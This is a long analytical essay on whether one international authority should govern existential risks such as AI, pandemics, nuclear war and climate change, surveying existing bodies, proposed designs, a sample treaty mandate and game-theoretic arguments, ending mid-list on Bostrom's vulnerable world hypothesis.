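# Should one global body have authority over all existential risks, including AI?

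## Existential risks and the international bodies that deal with them now

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The usual candidates are artificial intelligence, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and extreme climate change, and a different set of international bodies deals with each. One proposal is to create an all-risk authority, a single international institution with binding powers over every existential risk. How much it would add depends on how large the risks are and on the powers of the existing bodies, most of which are allowed to do less than their names suggest.

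### What counts as existential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of an existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002). It is a risk whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth, or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Bostrom's examples of what doesn't qualify include a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years, which would be horrible but which humanity could eventually recover from. Because the definition covers permanent loss of potential as well as extinction, it would include a similar empire that nobody could ever remove.

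Global catastrophic risk is a broader category that covers risks of serious harm to people across the world, including harm from which humanity might recover. Definitions vary, but *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) sets the threshold at the loss of 10% or more of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people today. The philosopher Toby Ord writes in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024) that Covid-19 may have killed more than 25 million people. That is about a thirtieth of Rhodes and Kemp's threshold.

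Nuclear war and climate change clearly belong in the wider class. Researchers disagree about whether they belong in the narrower one, and for nuclear war they disagree mostly about whether survivors would rebuild or the collapse would keep getting worse. The smoke from a full exchange could cool the planet and ruin harvests for years, a "nuclear winter" that would cause famine across the world. Rhodes and Kemp judge that arms reductions have not gone far enough to rule this out. Ord knows of no scientific pathway from an all-out war with current arsenals to human extinction, nor of a solid account of how such a war would end civilisation permanently. But Rhodes and Kemp treat a global collapse as the lower bound of existential risk, because nobody knows how a collapse would go in a world that still contains weapons of mass destruction.

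Much of the existential risk from climate change lies in the extreme cases, which have become less likely. The key quantity is climate sensitivity, the warming that follows from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. When Ord wrote *The Precipice*, the book that preceded the 2024 talk, the UN's climate science panel gave a likely range of 1.5–4.5°C, with about a 1 in 6 chance that the figure was higher. The panel has since narrowed that range to 2.5–4°C and now thinks it 95% likely that the figure is below 5°C. Emissions have also moved away from the worst pathway that modellers use. Three degrees of warming would still be unacceptable, but these changes weaken the case that climate change could end humanity's prospects.

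The dispute matters for anyone drafting a mandate (the legal statement of what a body may act on and by what means). If the text covers "existential risks" without naming them, any government could plausibly argue that it excludes nuclear weapons and fossil fuels.

### How likely they are

The most often quoted estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe are Ord's, from *The Precipice* (2020). They total about 1 in 6 over the following hundred years, though Ord wrote that each could easily be three times higher or lower.

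| Risk | Ord's estimate, 2020 | Range if off by a factor of three | Ord's revision, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 1 in 3 to 1 in 30 | Mixed |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 90 | Mixed |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 330 to 1 in 3,000 | Up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 330 to 1 in 3,000 | Down |

Most of the remainder comes from unforeseen dangers (1 in 30) and a mixed group that includes nanotechnology and dystopias (1 in 50).

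These estimates are one careful person's judgements. No one has measured these risks, and Ord warned readers not to take the numbers as precise or fully objective. He admits that they could be off by a factor of three, but even if the AI figure were three times too high and the nuclear figure three times too low, AI would still be about ten times as dangerous as nuclear war. The researcher Michael Aird, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), doubted that a factor of three was enough and thought errors of ten or more quite possible. If the AI figure were ten times too high and the nuclear figure ten times too low, both risks would be 1 in 100. Aird also pointed out that "unaligned AI" might mean only systems that seize control for themselves, or might also include systems that faithfully obey a would-be tyrant. A world authority would need rather different powers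 to deal with each.

In the 2024 revision, Ord described the direction in which risks had moved but gave no new numbers, on the ground that none had moved far. Ord judged that nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last arms treaty between Russia and the United States was about to expire, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace, had left the field. On pandemics, Ord weighed the speed of the Covid vaccines against weak spending on defences for the next outbreak. On AI, Ord weighed new government interest against a race between the largest technology companies. Ord also took comfort from the fact that language models were not inherently agents, but companies have since built agents out of them. In a later interview, The Generalist's *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, Ord still put the total risk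 at roughly one in six.

Other estimates differ widely. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records at predicting near-term events, argue with each other, but their views did not converge. The experts ended up thinking extinction about ten times as likely as the superforecasters did, according to *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a review of such forecasts. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute checked the forecasts on the 38 questions (out of 172) that had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. They had given a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Across all subjects, though, the two groups were about equally accurate,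 and accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk, so these results give little help in choosing between the groups' estimates of extinction risk.

The newest estimate I would compare with Ord's is from February 2026, when 59 people due to attend a summit of specialists gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

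Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Most people who work on a danger full time already thought it was large when they started, so the median is better evidence of the field's opinion than of the actual risk.

Estimates also depend heavily on how the question is worded. The 2022 superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 4%. That is forty times Ord's figure for nuclear war, but the two are compatible because Ord was estimating the chance of permanent ruin.

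### The ladder of powers

International bodies differ most in their power over unwilling states. Their powers can be ranked in five levels, from weakest to strongest. A body may advise, through research, warnings and recommendations. It may set standards that states accept as law. It may inspect states to check whether they keep to the standards. It may license an activity, so that nobody can lawfully carry it out without the body's permission. Finally, it may enforce, by sanctions or by force.

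| Body | Advise | Set standards | Inspect | License | Enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly civil nuclear material | No | No, it reports to the Security Council |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Barely | A ban on the weapons | No | No | No |
| World Health Organization | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| UN climate convention and Paris Agreement | Yes | Mostly on procedure | Reviews states' own reports | No | No |
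| UN Security Council | Seldom | Occasionally | Can order it | No | Yes |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Little | Yes | No | No | No |

The licensing column is empty because states license reactors, laboratories and power stations themselves, and no international body in the table can refuse permission for any of them.

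### Nuclear weapons

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the most authority of the specialised bodies. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the agency's inspectors check that they are not diverting material from civil programmes. If a state breaks its obligations, the agency's board can report it to the Security Council but has no further power of its own. Inspectors' access depends heavily on the state's continued cooperation. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2009, and Iran suspended cooperation by law in July 2025, after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

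The agency has no authority over the nuclear powers' arsenals, which are the source of the existential risk. Treaties between Washington and Moscow set the limits on those arsenals. The last of them, New START, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The two governments used its only permitted extension in 2021, and it lapsed in February 2026. Ord had expected that warhead numbers, which had been falling since 1986, would most likely rise once the treaty was gone.

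### Biological weapons and pandemics

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but almost no institution supports it. When Rhodes and Kemp studied it in 2019, a support unit of three people served the whole convention. The Chemical Weapons Convention had an organisation that employed around 500 staff, had a budget of about €70 million a year and carried out inspections. In the early 2000s, negotiators failed to agree on a system of verification (checks that states keep their commitments) for the biological treaty. In 2022 the parties set up a working group to take up the question again.

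Better inspection would not close another gap in the convention, which prohibits only work for hostile purposes. A scientist who makes a virus more transmissible for peaceful study does not violate the convention. Ord counts this research among the most worrying sources of an extreme pandemic because pathogens escape from laboratories more often than people realise.

The World Health Organization (WHO) deals with disease outbreaks, whatever their cause. Its International Health Regulations require states to report dangerous events and to maintain a basic capacity to detect and contain them. The WHO can declare an emergency and recommend measures, but it cannot send investigators into a country that refuses them or penalize a government that ignores its advice. The United States, long its largest funder, gave notice of withdrawal in January 2025 and left a year later.

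The WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but it cannot open for signature until countries agree on an annex about sharing pathogens and the products that companies make from them. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* describes the dispute after the July 2026 round. Richer countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. Developing countries object that they would then hand over their data with no guarantee of getting the resulting vaccines. Talks in the autumn did not settle the dispute either, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. This slow progress is fair evidence against more ambitious schemes, since the treaty covers only one risk and was negotiated just after a pandemic that had hurt every party to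 it.

### Climate change

The 1992 UN climate convention is a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and institutions and leaves binding detail to later agreements. The current one, the 2015 Paris Agreement, requires each state to submit a target and report on progress, but lets the state decide how large the target is. Rhodes and Kemp doubted that it could hold warming to 1.5–2°C, because compliance is weak and nobody had shown that voluntary pledges would become stricter with each round. They also noted that the agreement never mentions fossil fuels, and that the climate treaties have no mechanism for responding quickly if the climate approaches a tipping point. An institution built around average outcomes is poorly placed to deal with the unlikely extremes that lead people to call climate change an existential risk.

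The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026. That month the Trump administration announced that it would also leave the 1992 UN climate convention. Withdrawal takes a year from formal notice, so it could not take effect before January 2027.

### The Security Council

On paper, the UN Security Council already has something close to authority over all existential risks. The UN Charter lets it decide what counts as a threat to international peace, and its decisions on such threats bind every member state. It can impose sanctions and authorise war. It has also used its powers beyond armed conflict. In 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to peace and security. In 2004, in Resolution 1540, it ordered all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups, which came close to making law for the whole world.

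The Council therefore lacks willingness more than legal power. Any of its five permanent members can veto a decision, and all five have nuclear weapons. The Council also has no standing staff assigned to look for catastrophic risks before they become crises.

### Artificial intelligence

In 2019 Rhodes and Kemp described the development of highly capable AI as ungoverned at the international level, with company self-regulation and expert networks filling the gap. Governments have since created several institutions, including the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, and the panel released a preliminary report there. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) highlights the report's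 evidence on human rights violations, harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions. The paper comes from a human-rights advocacy group, which may have shaped the selection. Both UN institutions have the lowest level of authority, and the initiatives that the Secretary-General announced at the meeting, including a child safety pledge and a fund for AI, do not amount to control over anyone's AI development.

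In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Countries outside Europe can also join. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* lists duties under the treaty, such as telling users when AI has generated the content they see and keeping AI from undermining democratic processes. The United States, Japan, Canada and Israel have signed it, according to Newsbeast's *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη*. The European Parliament voted by 455 to 101 for the EU to join, but the EU's member governments still had to approve this when SUD.UA's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту* reported the vote.

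The treaty mainly covers the use of AI by public authorities and companies acting for them. It excludes national defence and gives no international body the right to examine or stop the training of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. States have therefore built the least international oversight for AI, the risk that Ord ranks highest.

### Where the gaps are

Catherine Rhodes and Luke Kemp, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, tried to map the whole field. They listed the institutions that deal with each of eight hazards, from AI to super-volcanic eruptions, and two underlying drivers, inequality and ecological collapse. They counted expert networks, companies and campaign groups as well as treaties and UN agencies, and recorded what the institutions for each problem covered and missed. The grading is qualitative and has no scoring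 rule, so other researchers might have graded some cases differently. The work predates Covid-19 and the withdrawals of 2026.

They found clusters of rules on nuclear weapons, on climate change, and on disease together with biological and chemical weapons, though mostly without effective enforcement. For other risks, the original 2020 report's abstract describes a landscape "littered more with gaps than effective" policy. The attention a risk receives does not closely match its danger. Super-eruptions happen about once in 17,000 years, and globally catastrophic asteroid impacts about once in several hundred thousand. Yet asteroids have a UN committee, a warning network and a group that plans deflection missions, while no global organisation has a mandate to manage volcanic risk.

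*The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* finds that almost every regime concentrates on prevention and leaves the aftermath to general disaster agencies, which governments designed for floods and earthquakes. A nuclear winter, a super-eruption and a large asteroid would all do much of their damage by cooling the planet and destroying harvests. One plan for feeding people without normal agriculture would serve for all three, which is a reason to treat these risks together, but no organisation is currently responsible for it. The survey also contains evidence for treating risks separately. Its clearest success is the Montreal Protocol, a treaty on the ozone layer alone, which did better than broader agreements without real penalties. The paper attributes this largely to the protocol's enforcement mechanism and its restrictions on trade with countries that stay out.

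Rhodes and Kemp recommend research into measures that reduce several risks together, "tail risk treaties" that step up action quickly when warning signs appear, and more capacity at the UN to foresee catastrophes. They would consider a coordinating body across the UN system if it turns out that acting on one risk can make another worse. These proposals fall far short of an authority that could inspect, license or punish.

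## What a single authority over all existential risks could be

A "global body" for existential risk may mean anything from a crisis meeting to a world state. Most proposals resemble one of four designs. These are, from weakest to strongest, an emergency platform inside the United Nations, a convention on dangerous technologies, a federal world government with limited powers, and what Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. None comes with a treaty text ready to sign, so a drafter would have to work out most of the detail.

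### An emergency platform

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, set out the platform in *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023). It would be a set of protocols with no standing body. During a "complex global shock", the Secretary-General would call together governments, UN agencies, international lenders, companies and outside experts, and press each to commit money, technical help or changes in policy. A shock qualifies if it severely disrupts life for a large share of the world's people and spreads from one sector into others. Guterres counted at least two this century, Covid-19 and the 2022 rise in the cost of living.

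That definition is much wider than existential risk, yet Guterres's list of seven possible future shocks omits nuclear war and AI. It does include pandemics, releases of biological agents, large cyberattacks and disasters in outer space. Nuclear war and AI would have to come under the last item, "unforeseen risks", which is a poor fit because people have foreseen both for decades.

Guterres asked the General Assembly for a standing authority to convene the platform automatically. Member states liked the idea in early talks but wanted to know what would activate the platform, who would belong to it and who would pay for it. The Pact for the Future, which they adopted at the Summit of the Future in 2024, did not give him that authority. Under the Pact's *Action 54(a)*, the UN is only to "consider approaches" to such shocks "within existing authorities". By mid-2025, UN staff had formed a task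 team and written a short paper, and they planned to consult governments later that year.

Adam Day (2024), in *The Summit of the Future is a Chance to 'Human Proof'*, written at the UN University before the summit, expected little more. Day thought world government was out of the question and noted that even the platform was contentious. "Human-proofing" means designing institutions to offset human failings, such as the habit of putting the present first. Day suggested legal rights for future generations and a regular "gap report" comparing the largest risks with the world's preparations for them. Day also argued against central decision-making, citing research in which diverse groups of amateurs solved problems better than small groups of experts. The best-known result of this kind, by Lu Hong and Scott Page, comes from a mathematical model, so it is weak evidence about who should regulate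 pathogens.

The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) suggested a permanent version of this design, a UN Office of Existential Risk Reduction. It would start as a team inside an existing agency and look for dangers that fall between agencies' remits. The report predicted disputes over jurisdiction and trouble finding steady funding. It also warned that a weak office could do harm, because other agencies might decide that these risks were no longer their responsibility. Both the office and the platform could only advise and coordinate.

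### A convention on dangerous technologies

Grant Wilson's 2013 paper *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* proposed a treaty with far more power. Wilson, then at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, wanted the treaty to cover bioengineering, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence from the start and other technologies later. One argument for a single treaty was that the three fields overlap, since an advanced AI might invent new technologies in the other two. Another was that national bans move dangerous work elsewhere. For example, the physicist Richard Seed, who hoped to be the first to clone a human, threatened to do it in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned it.

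The treaty would create a body of experts modelled on the US Environmental Protection Agency, which writes and enforces detailed rules under broad laws. The body could require permits, set laboratory safety rules or ban a technology. Laboratories doing sufficiently dangerous work would register internationally and open their records to inspectors, and those that broke the safety rules would pay heavy fines. An international court could take over enforcement and hear complaints from citizens.

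The experts could restrict or prohibit a technology if they found "reasonable grounds for concern" that its risk exceeded an acceptable level. Its developers would then have to rebut the concern before they could continue. Wilson's example is a swarm of tiny robots built to search for oil underground.

Wilson offers two rules for risks whose probability nobody can estimate. Under the first, the experts consider the worst case and require any precautions that have a modest cost, such as a failsafe in any superintelligent AI that controls weapons. Under the second, they restrict the technology until its developers can show that they can keep the risk below the catastrophic level. A drafter would have to choose between the rules because they conflict for frontier AI. The first could require a failsafe, which might be cheap, but it would not require a halt to development, as the second would,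 because a halt would certainly be expensive.

States would keep control over the treaty's scope. The experts would draft a resolution to add a technology, and it would bind every party if a majority or two-thirds of the parties voted for it. The parties could also overturn the experts' decisions by a similar vote. Wilson took this from the Montreal Protocol, whose parties can tighten limits on ozone-depleting chemicals by a two-thirds vote.

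Wilson and Baum (2013), in *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, looked for an existing organisation that could host the treaty and found none that fitted. The WHO's mandate doesn't cover AI, and the UN Environment Programme's doesn't seem to cover AI or engineered viruses. Wilson and Baum leaned towards a new body. Wilson's own paper has no funding formula, though it recommends the UN as a home partly for its money. That reason has weakened, because the Stimson Center's *Global Governance Innovation Report 2026* describes the UN as in an "extreme liquidity crisis".

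### A federal world government

In *Planet in Peril* (2022), the historian Michael Bess wants to change the whole system in which states compete. The book covers climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI. Bess leaves asteroids and super-volcanoes to observatories and food stockpiles, because they strike rarely and people could do little to stop them. He also omits physics experiments and runaway nanotechnology because, he says, experts have examined those fears and dismissed them.

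National governments would keep running most daily affairs and would hand over only global matters such as military security, climate and dangerous technologies. The change would come in stages. For now, Bess (2022), in *Taking the United Nations Up a Notch*, recommends measures that need no new world institutions, including pacts among willing countries to cut emissions, better pandemic preparation, government oversight of synthetic biology and more research on AI safety. For 2100, Bess adds an elected World Parliament, a more representative Security Council and a standing UN army.

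*Global Government in a World of Democracies and Dictatorships* (2022) places the finished system in 2150. By then the UN would have a world constitution, a world court, a more active WHO, an Office for Emerging Technologies and an Office for Climate Change Mitigation. Votes weighted by each country's population and economic power would replace the veto. Dictatorships would be members too. Bess cites as a precedent the 1980s agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to allow limited inspections of each other's military sites. The UN could impose sanctions and use collective military force against states that broke the rules.

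Bess calls 2150 a speculative benchmark, but even as a rough date it is a serious problem for this design. Ord's estimates cover the century after 2020, so the mature system would arrive about thirty years after that period ends. The schedule also assumed slow progress in AI. In the book, published in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released, Bess wrote that AI posed no existential danger yet and expected machines with broadly human abilities to be a concern three to five decades later.

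### A singleton

Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory.

A singleton could be a world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist, or even a moral code. If people who follow a code treat each other better than they treat outsiders, then once enough people follow it and can spot cheats, joining becomes worthwhile for everyone else. The code may end up coordinating the whole world without any government. Bostrom groups these arrangements together because they can all solve global coordination problems such as arms races. He thinks that a singleton will probably form eventually and that it could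 be good, bad or neutral.

A world government can also fall short of being a singleton. Bess's federation would not be one as long as some members had the weapons to defy it. But Bess hopes that national armies will shrink and that the UN will acquire an army of its own. If this went far enough, the federation would become a singleton, even without a vote to create one.

| | Emergency platform | Technology convention | Federal world government | Singleton |
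|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any "complex global shock" | Bioengineering, nanotechnology, AI and later additions | Nuclear weapons, climate, pandemics, AI | Whatever it chooses |
| Who triggers action | Secretary-General | Expert body | Members, by weighted vote | The singleton itself |
| Highest power | Advise | License, with fines for violators | Enforce, if necessary by force | Enforce, without rivals |
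| Members | UN states, plus invited companies and experts | States that join the treaty | Democracies and dictatorships | Everyone within its reach |
| Funding | Participants' pledges | No formula | Possible savings from smaller armies | Taxes |

Bess suggests spending the savings from smaller armies on reducing world poverty, which would leave the new institutions in need of another source.

### A specimen mandate

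None of these designs quite matches an all-risk authority. The platform has no binding powers, and Wilson's treaty leaves out nuclear weapons and climate change. The two strongest designs extend well beyond existential risk. A mandate for the authority would need roughly the range of risks Bess covers and the treaty machinery Wilson proposes. The sample mandate here is invented, with numbers chosen to make it testable.

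1. Purpose. The authority shall reduce the risk of human extinction and of any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.
2. Scope. Its binding powers cover only the activities in this annex:
   - training an AI model with more than 10²⁶ operations of compute
   - making a pathogen more transmissible or more lethal to people
   - holding more than 1,000 nuclear warheads
   - cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight
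   - emitting greenhouse gases, but only while the expert panel puts the chance of warming above 6°C at 5% or more.
3. Additions. The expert panel may propose a new activity if it has reasonable grounds to think that the activity carries at least a 1 in 10,000 chance per decade of existential catastrophe. Two-thirds of the voting weight can add it for five years, and can renew it.
4. Powers. The authority may advise on any existential risk. For activities in the annex it may also set standards, inspect, license, and punish violations with fines and trade sanctions. It may not use armed force.
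5. Emergencies. The panel may suspend any activity, listed or not, for up to 90 days. Only a vote under clause 3 can extend the suspension.
6. Members and votes. Any state may join. Half of a member's voting weight depends on its share of the members' total population and half on its share of their economic output. No member has a veto.
7. Funding. Each member pays 0.001% of its national income a year, and licence holders pay fees.
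8. Limits. An independent court may annul any act outside the mandate. A member may leave on one year's notice. The mandate expires after 20 years unless two-thirds of the voting weight renews it.

If every state joined, clause 7 would raise a little over $1 billion a year, more than ten times the budget of the chemical weapons inspectorate. That is cheap for the job, but the money would have to cover inspections in four very different fields.

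The numbers in clause 2 matter more, because they determine which governments the treaty would bind. The Global Priorities Project cites a model in which a war with 4,000 nuclear weapons cools the planet by about 8°C and stops food production for four to five years. Other models suggest that even 100 weapons could put two billion people at risk of starvation, though that may be pessimistic. A limit of 1,000 warheads is meant to prevent the first kind of war and would bind only the United States and Russia. A limit of 100 is meant to prevent the second and, based on public estimates of the arsenals, would also bind China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan. Choosing "global catastrophic" over "existential" in clause 1 could therefore lead five more nuclear powers to oppose the treaty.

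The climate item raises a different problem. The same report cites the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman, who put the chance of eventually reaching 6°C at about 10% if emissions stayed on a medium-high path. At that probability, every member's emissions would need the authority's permission. A newer estimate, using the narrower range for climate sensitivity, might well end that requirement. Nobody could plan a power station under a rule that could change with each estimate. The alternatives are to give the authority permanent control over energy or to leave emissions out, which seems better for a body concerned only with extremes.

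The AI threshold would also become outdated. President Biden's 2023 executive order set 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for reporting to the US government. As developers learn to build more capable models with the same compute, dangerous models could appear below any fixed threshold, so the panel would need the power to change it.

### Who decides what counts

Drafters have good reasons to drop the annex and give the authority power over "all existential risks". Unforeseen dangers make up about a fifth of Ord's estimate of total existential risk, and no list can name them in advance. New treaties are also slow. The Global Priorities Project notes that a ban on blinding laser weapons, a small change to the laws of war, came into force 12 years after a government first raised it.

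Specialists don't agree on what "existential risks" covers. Wilson includes nanotechnology, which Bess rules out. Wilson and Baum added geoengineering to Wilson's three technologies in the same year that Wilson's paper appeared. Guterres named neither AI nor nuclear war. Only dangerous biological agents appear on all of their lists. Severity is also hard to settle. Bess ranks harm in five levels, from the loss of a city to the end of all life. The middle level, a return to the Stone Age, raises the old dispute about whether survivors would rebuild.

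The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, is a good test case for a mandate over "all existential risks". Before it started, some physicists worried that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Bess writes that several teams of independent physicists studied the risk and convincingly ruled it out. Wilson complains that the laboratory's scientists were allowed to assess their own risks, that other experts still saw some danger, and that later accidents at the machine damaged the scientists' credibility. Wilson could demand that the authority stop the collider, Bess could reply that it had no jurisdiction, and the wording of the mandate would support both readings.

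Ordinary courts would struggle to settle such a dispute. As Wilson points out, American judges ask whether scientific evidence is testable and generally accepted, and nobody can test a claim about the end of the world.

Putting a number in the text helps only for some risks. If Ord's estimates for the century are spread evenly over ten decades, AI carries a risk of about 1 in 100 per decade and engineered pandemics about 1 in 300. Both are far above the 1 in 10,000 threshold in clause 3, and would remain above it even if Ord's figures were ten times too high. Nuclear war and climate change are exactly at the threshold. With Ord's own margin of error, each could be anywhere from 1 in 3,300 to 1 in 30,000. The panel could honestly place them above or below the threshold, and governments would know that when they chose its members.

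For that reason, the specimen names nuclear weapons in the annex rather than leaving them to the panel. It also regulates activities rather than hazards, because a mandate over hazards would include things no one can license. For example, if clause 3 covered global catastrophes as well as existential ones, super-eruptions would easily pass the test, since the chance of one is about 1 in 1,700 per decade. The authority could use its powers only to advise people to store food.

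The Security Council already has a broad mandate to maintain "peace and security". The Global Priorities Project thought it debatable whether that phrase covers existential risk at all, yet the Council stretched it to cover Ebola. In practice, the Council's most powerful members interpret the phrase to suit what they want at the time. An all-risk authority with an equally loose mandate would probably do a good deal about the risks others create but nothing about those its strongest members create.

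A list with a procedure for additions can also fail. Signs of failure would include an annex that stays the same for years while laboratories announce new abilities, or one that gains items with little connection to extinction, such as plastic pollution or inequality, both of which Day mentions among catastrophic risks. Clause 5 needs the closest watching because it lets the panel suspend unlisted activities, which brings back the vague wording for 90 days at a time. The current draft would allow the panel to issue a new suspension on the ninety-first day. A better version would forbid a second suspension on the same evidence.

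The Global Priorities Project's list of existential risks also includes global totalitarianism. Under the broad wording, the authority would be responsible for judging whether it had itself become a totalitarian threat. Clause 8 gives part of that job to a court, which would help only if the authority controlled neither the judges' posts nor their budget.

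## Which risks need a world authority

The specimen mandate covers five very different activities, and states might manage some of them well enough without a world authority. The economics of global public goods offers a way to tell which. These goods, such as a stable climate, benefit every country whether or not it helped pay for them, so each government is tempted to leave the work to others. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?*, sorts them by how the efforts of different states combine.

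### Whose effort matters

| Safety depends on | Example | If one state stays out |
|---|---|---|
| The best single effort | Deflecting an asteroid | Nothing changes, provided another state acts |
| The total effort | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | Little changes, unless it is a large emitter |
| The least careful actor | Eradicating smallpox | The whole effort can fail |
| Mutual restraint | Not using nuclear weapons | It matters only if that state could do the harm |

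The right-hand column is the most useful to a drafter, because a body needs power over unwilling states only where one of them could make the other states' efforts fail.

Asteroids give the weakest case for a world authority. *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, a short theoretical piece in *Resources*, considers a massive asteroid due to hit the Earth in 25 years. It argues that a single country would gain so much by deflecting the asteroid that it would pay for the whole mission. A review of *Why Cooperate?* adds that leaders would still prefer another capable country to pay, so without coordination the world will tend to get too little of this kind of protection.

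Limiting climate change depends on countries' combined effort. In 2007 even the United States and China each caused no more than a quarter of the problem, so neither could solve it alone. A treaty has to attract the large emitters, make them comply and demand deep cuts. *Resources* judged that the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of the time, failed on all three. Canada was more than 30% over its limit and had no incentive to comply. This is a good argument for sanctions but a poor one for universal membership, because small emitters can stay out without doing much damage.

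Pandemics fall into several classes at once. Eradicating a disease depends on the least careful actor. Smallpox was killing over a million people a year when the campaign against it began, and the last endemic case was in Somalia in 1977. If health workers there had failed to isolate the patient and vaccinate his contacts, the disease might still exist. Somalia's government fell in 1991, and the same campaign would probably fail today. Laboratory leaks are similar, since one badly run laboratory could start a pandemic. Inventing a vaccine depends more on the best effort, because only one team has to succeed. A world authority would therefore add more by inspecting laboratories than by running vaccine research.

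Preventing nuclear war depends on mutual restraint among the nine states that have nuclear weapons. An agreement that bound those nine would do nearly as much to prevent it as one that bound every state, but they are the hardest states to coerce.

### Where AI belongs

Researchers disagree about AI, largely because they have different disasters in mind. On one view, the risk depends on the least careful developer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one careless company could devastate the whole AI industry, while competition rewards every company for cutting corners. Shulman and Thornley point out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the developers who most underestimate the danger are also the most likely to go ahead, which makes the problem worse. If this view is right, AI resembles the leaky laboratory, and an authority would need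 to reach every developer.

Other work treats AI as a problem of mutual restraint. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-seeking companies that share a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. The risk grows as the more capable company gets further ahead of safety research. Both companies race if the risk is low, but if it is high, racing is no longer stable and they hold each other back without government enforcement. In between, racing and restraint are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other. Restraint is harder if companies can hide new capabilities until release, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

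Inspectors who make capabilities visible might be enough, then, in the middle range of risk, but not when risk is low. "Low" here means low for the companies, which in this model care only about lost profits, so a danger too small to stop a company could still be far too large for everyone else.

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, draws a similar distinction using a game in which two parties decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same. If each launch adds its own risk, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each party does better by launching no matter what the other does, though both would prefer that neither did. If a second launch adds no further risk, the game is a stag hunt, in which each party will hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same. Penalties can solve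 a Prisoner's Dilemma, but a stag hunt may need only good verification, which states are much more likely to accept than penalties.

AI may not fit into a single class. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises work by Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum in which outcomes can depend on a single actor or on some combination of actors. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of what AI researchers from around the world agree on, says that coalitions are often better placed to address AI risks than individual companies or countries, which is well short of calling for a world authority.

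### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Barrett's classes help with dangers that are already known. The best-known argument for a more general authority concerns dangers that nobody has discovered yet. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and humanity cannot put a ball back.

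Bostrom's main illustration is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. Real ones need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but in his example anyone could make one from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government could try to suppress the physics, but scientists elsewhere would rediscover it, and nobody could confiscate all the glass in the world. Millions of people would be able to destroy a city, and some of them would do it.

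The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless humanity sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". A world in that condition has three features:

- States can't watch people closely enough to reliably prevent crimes, even those that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
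- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national security interests are involved.
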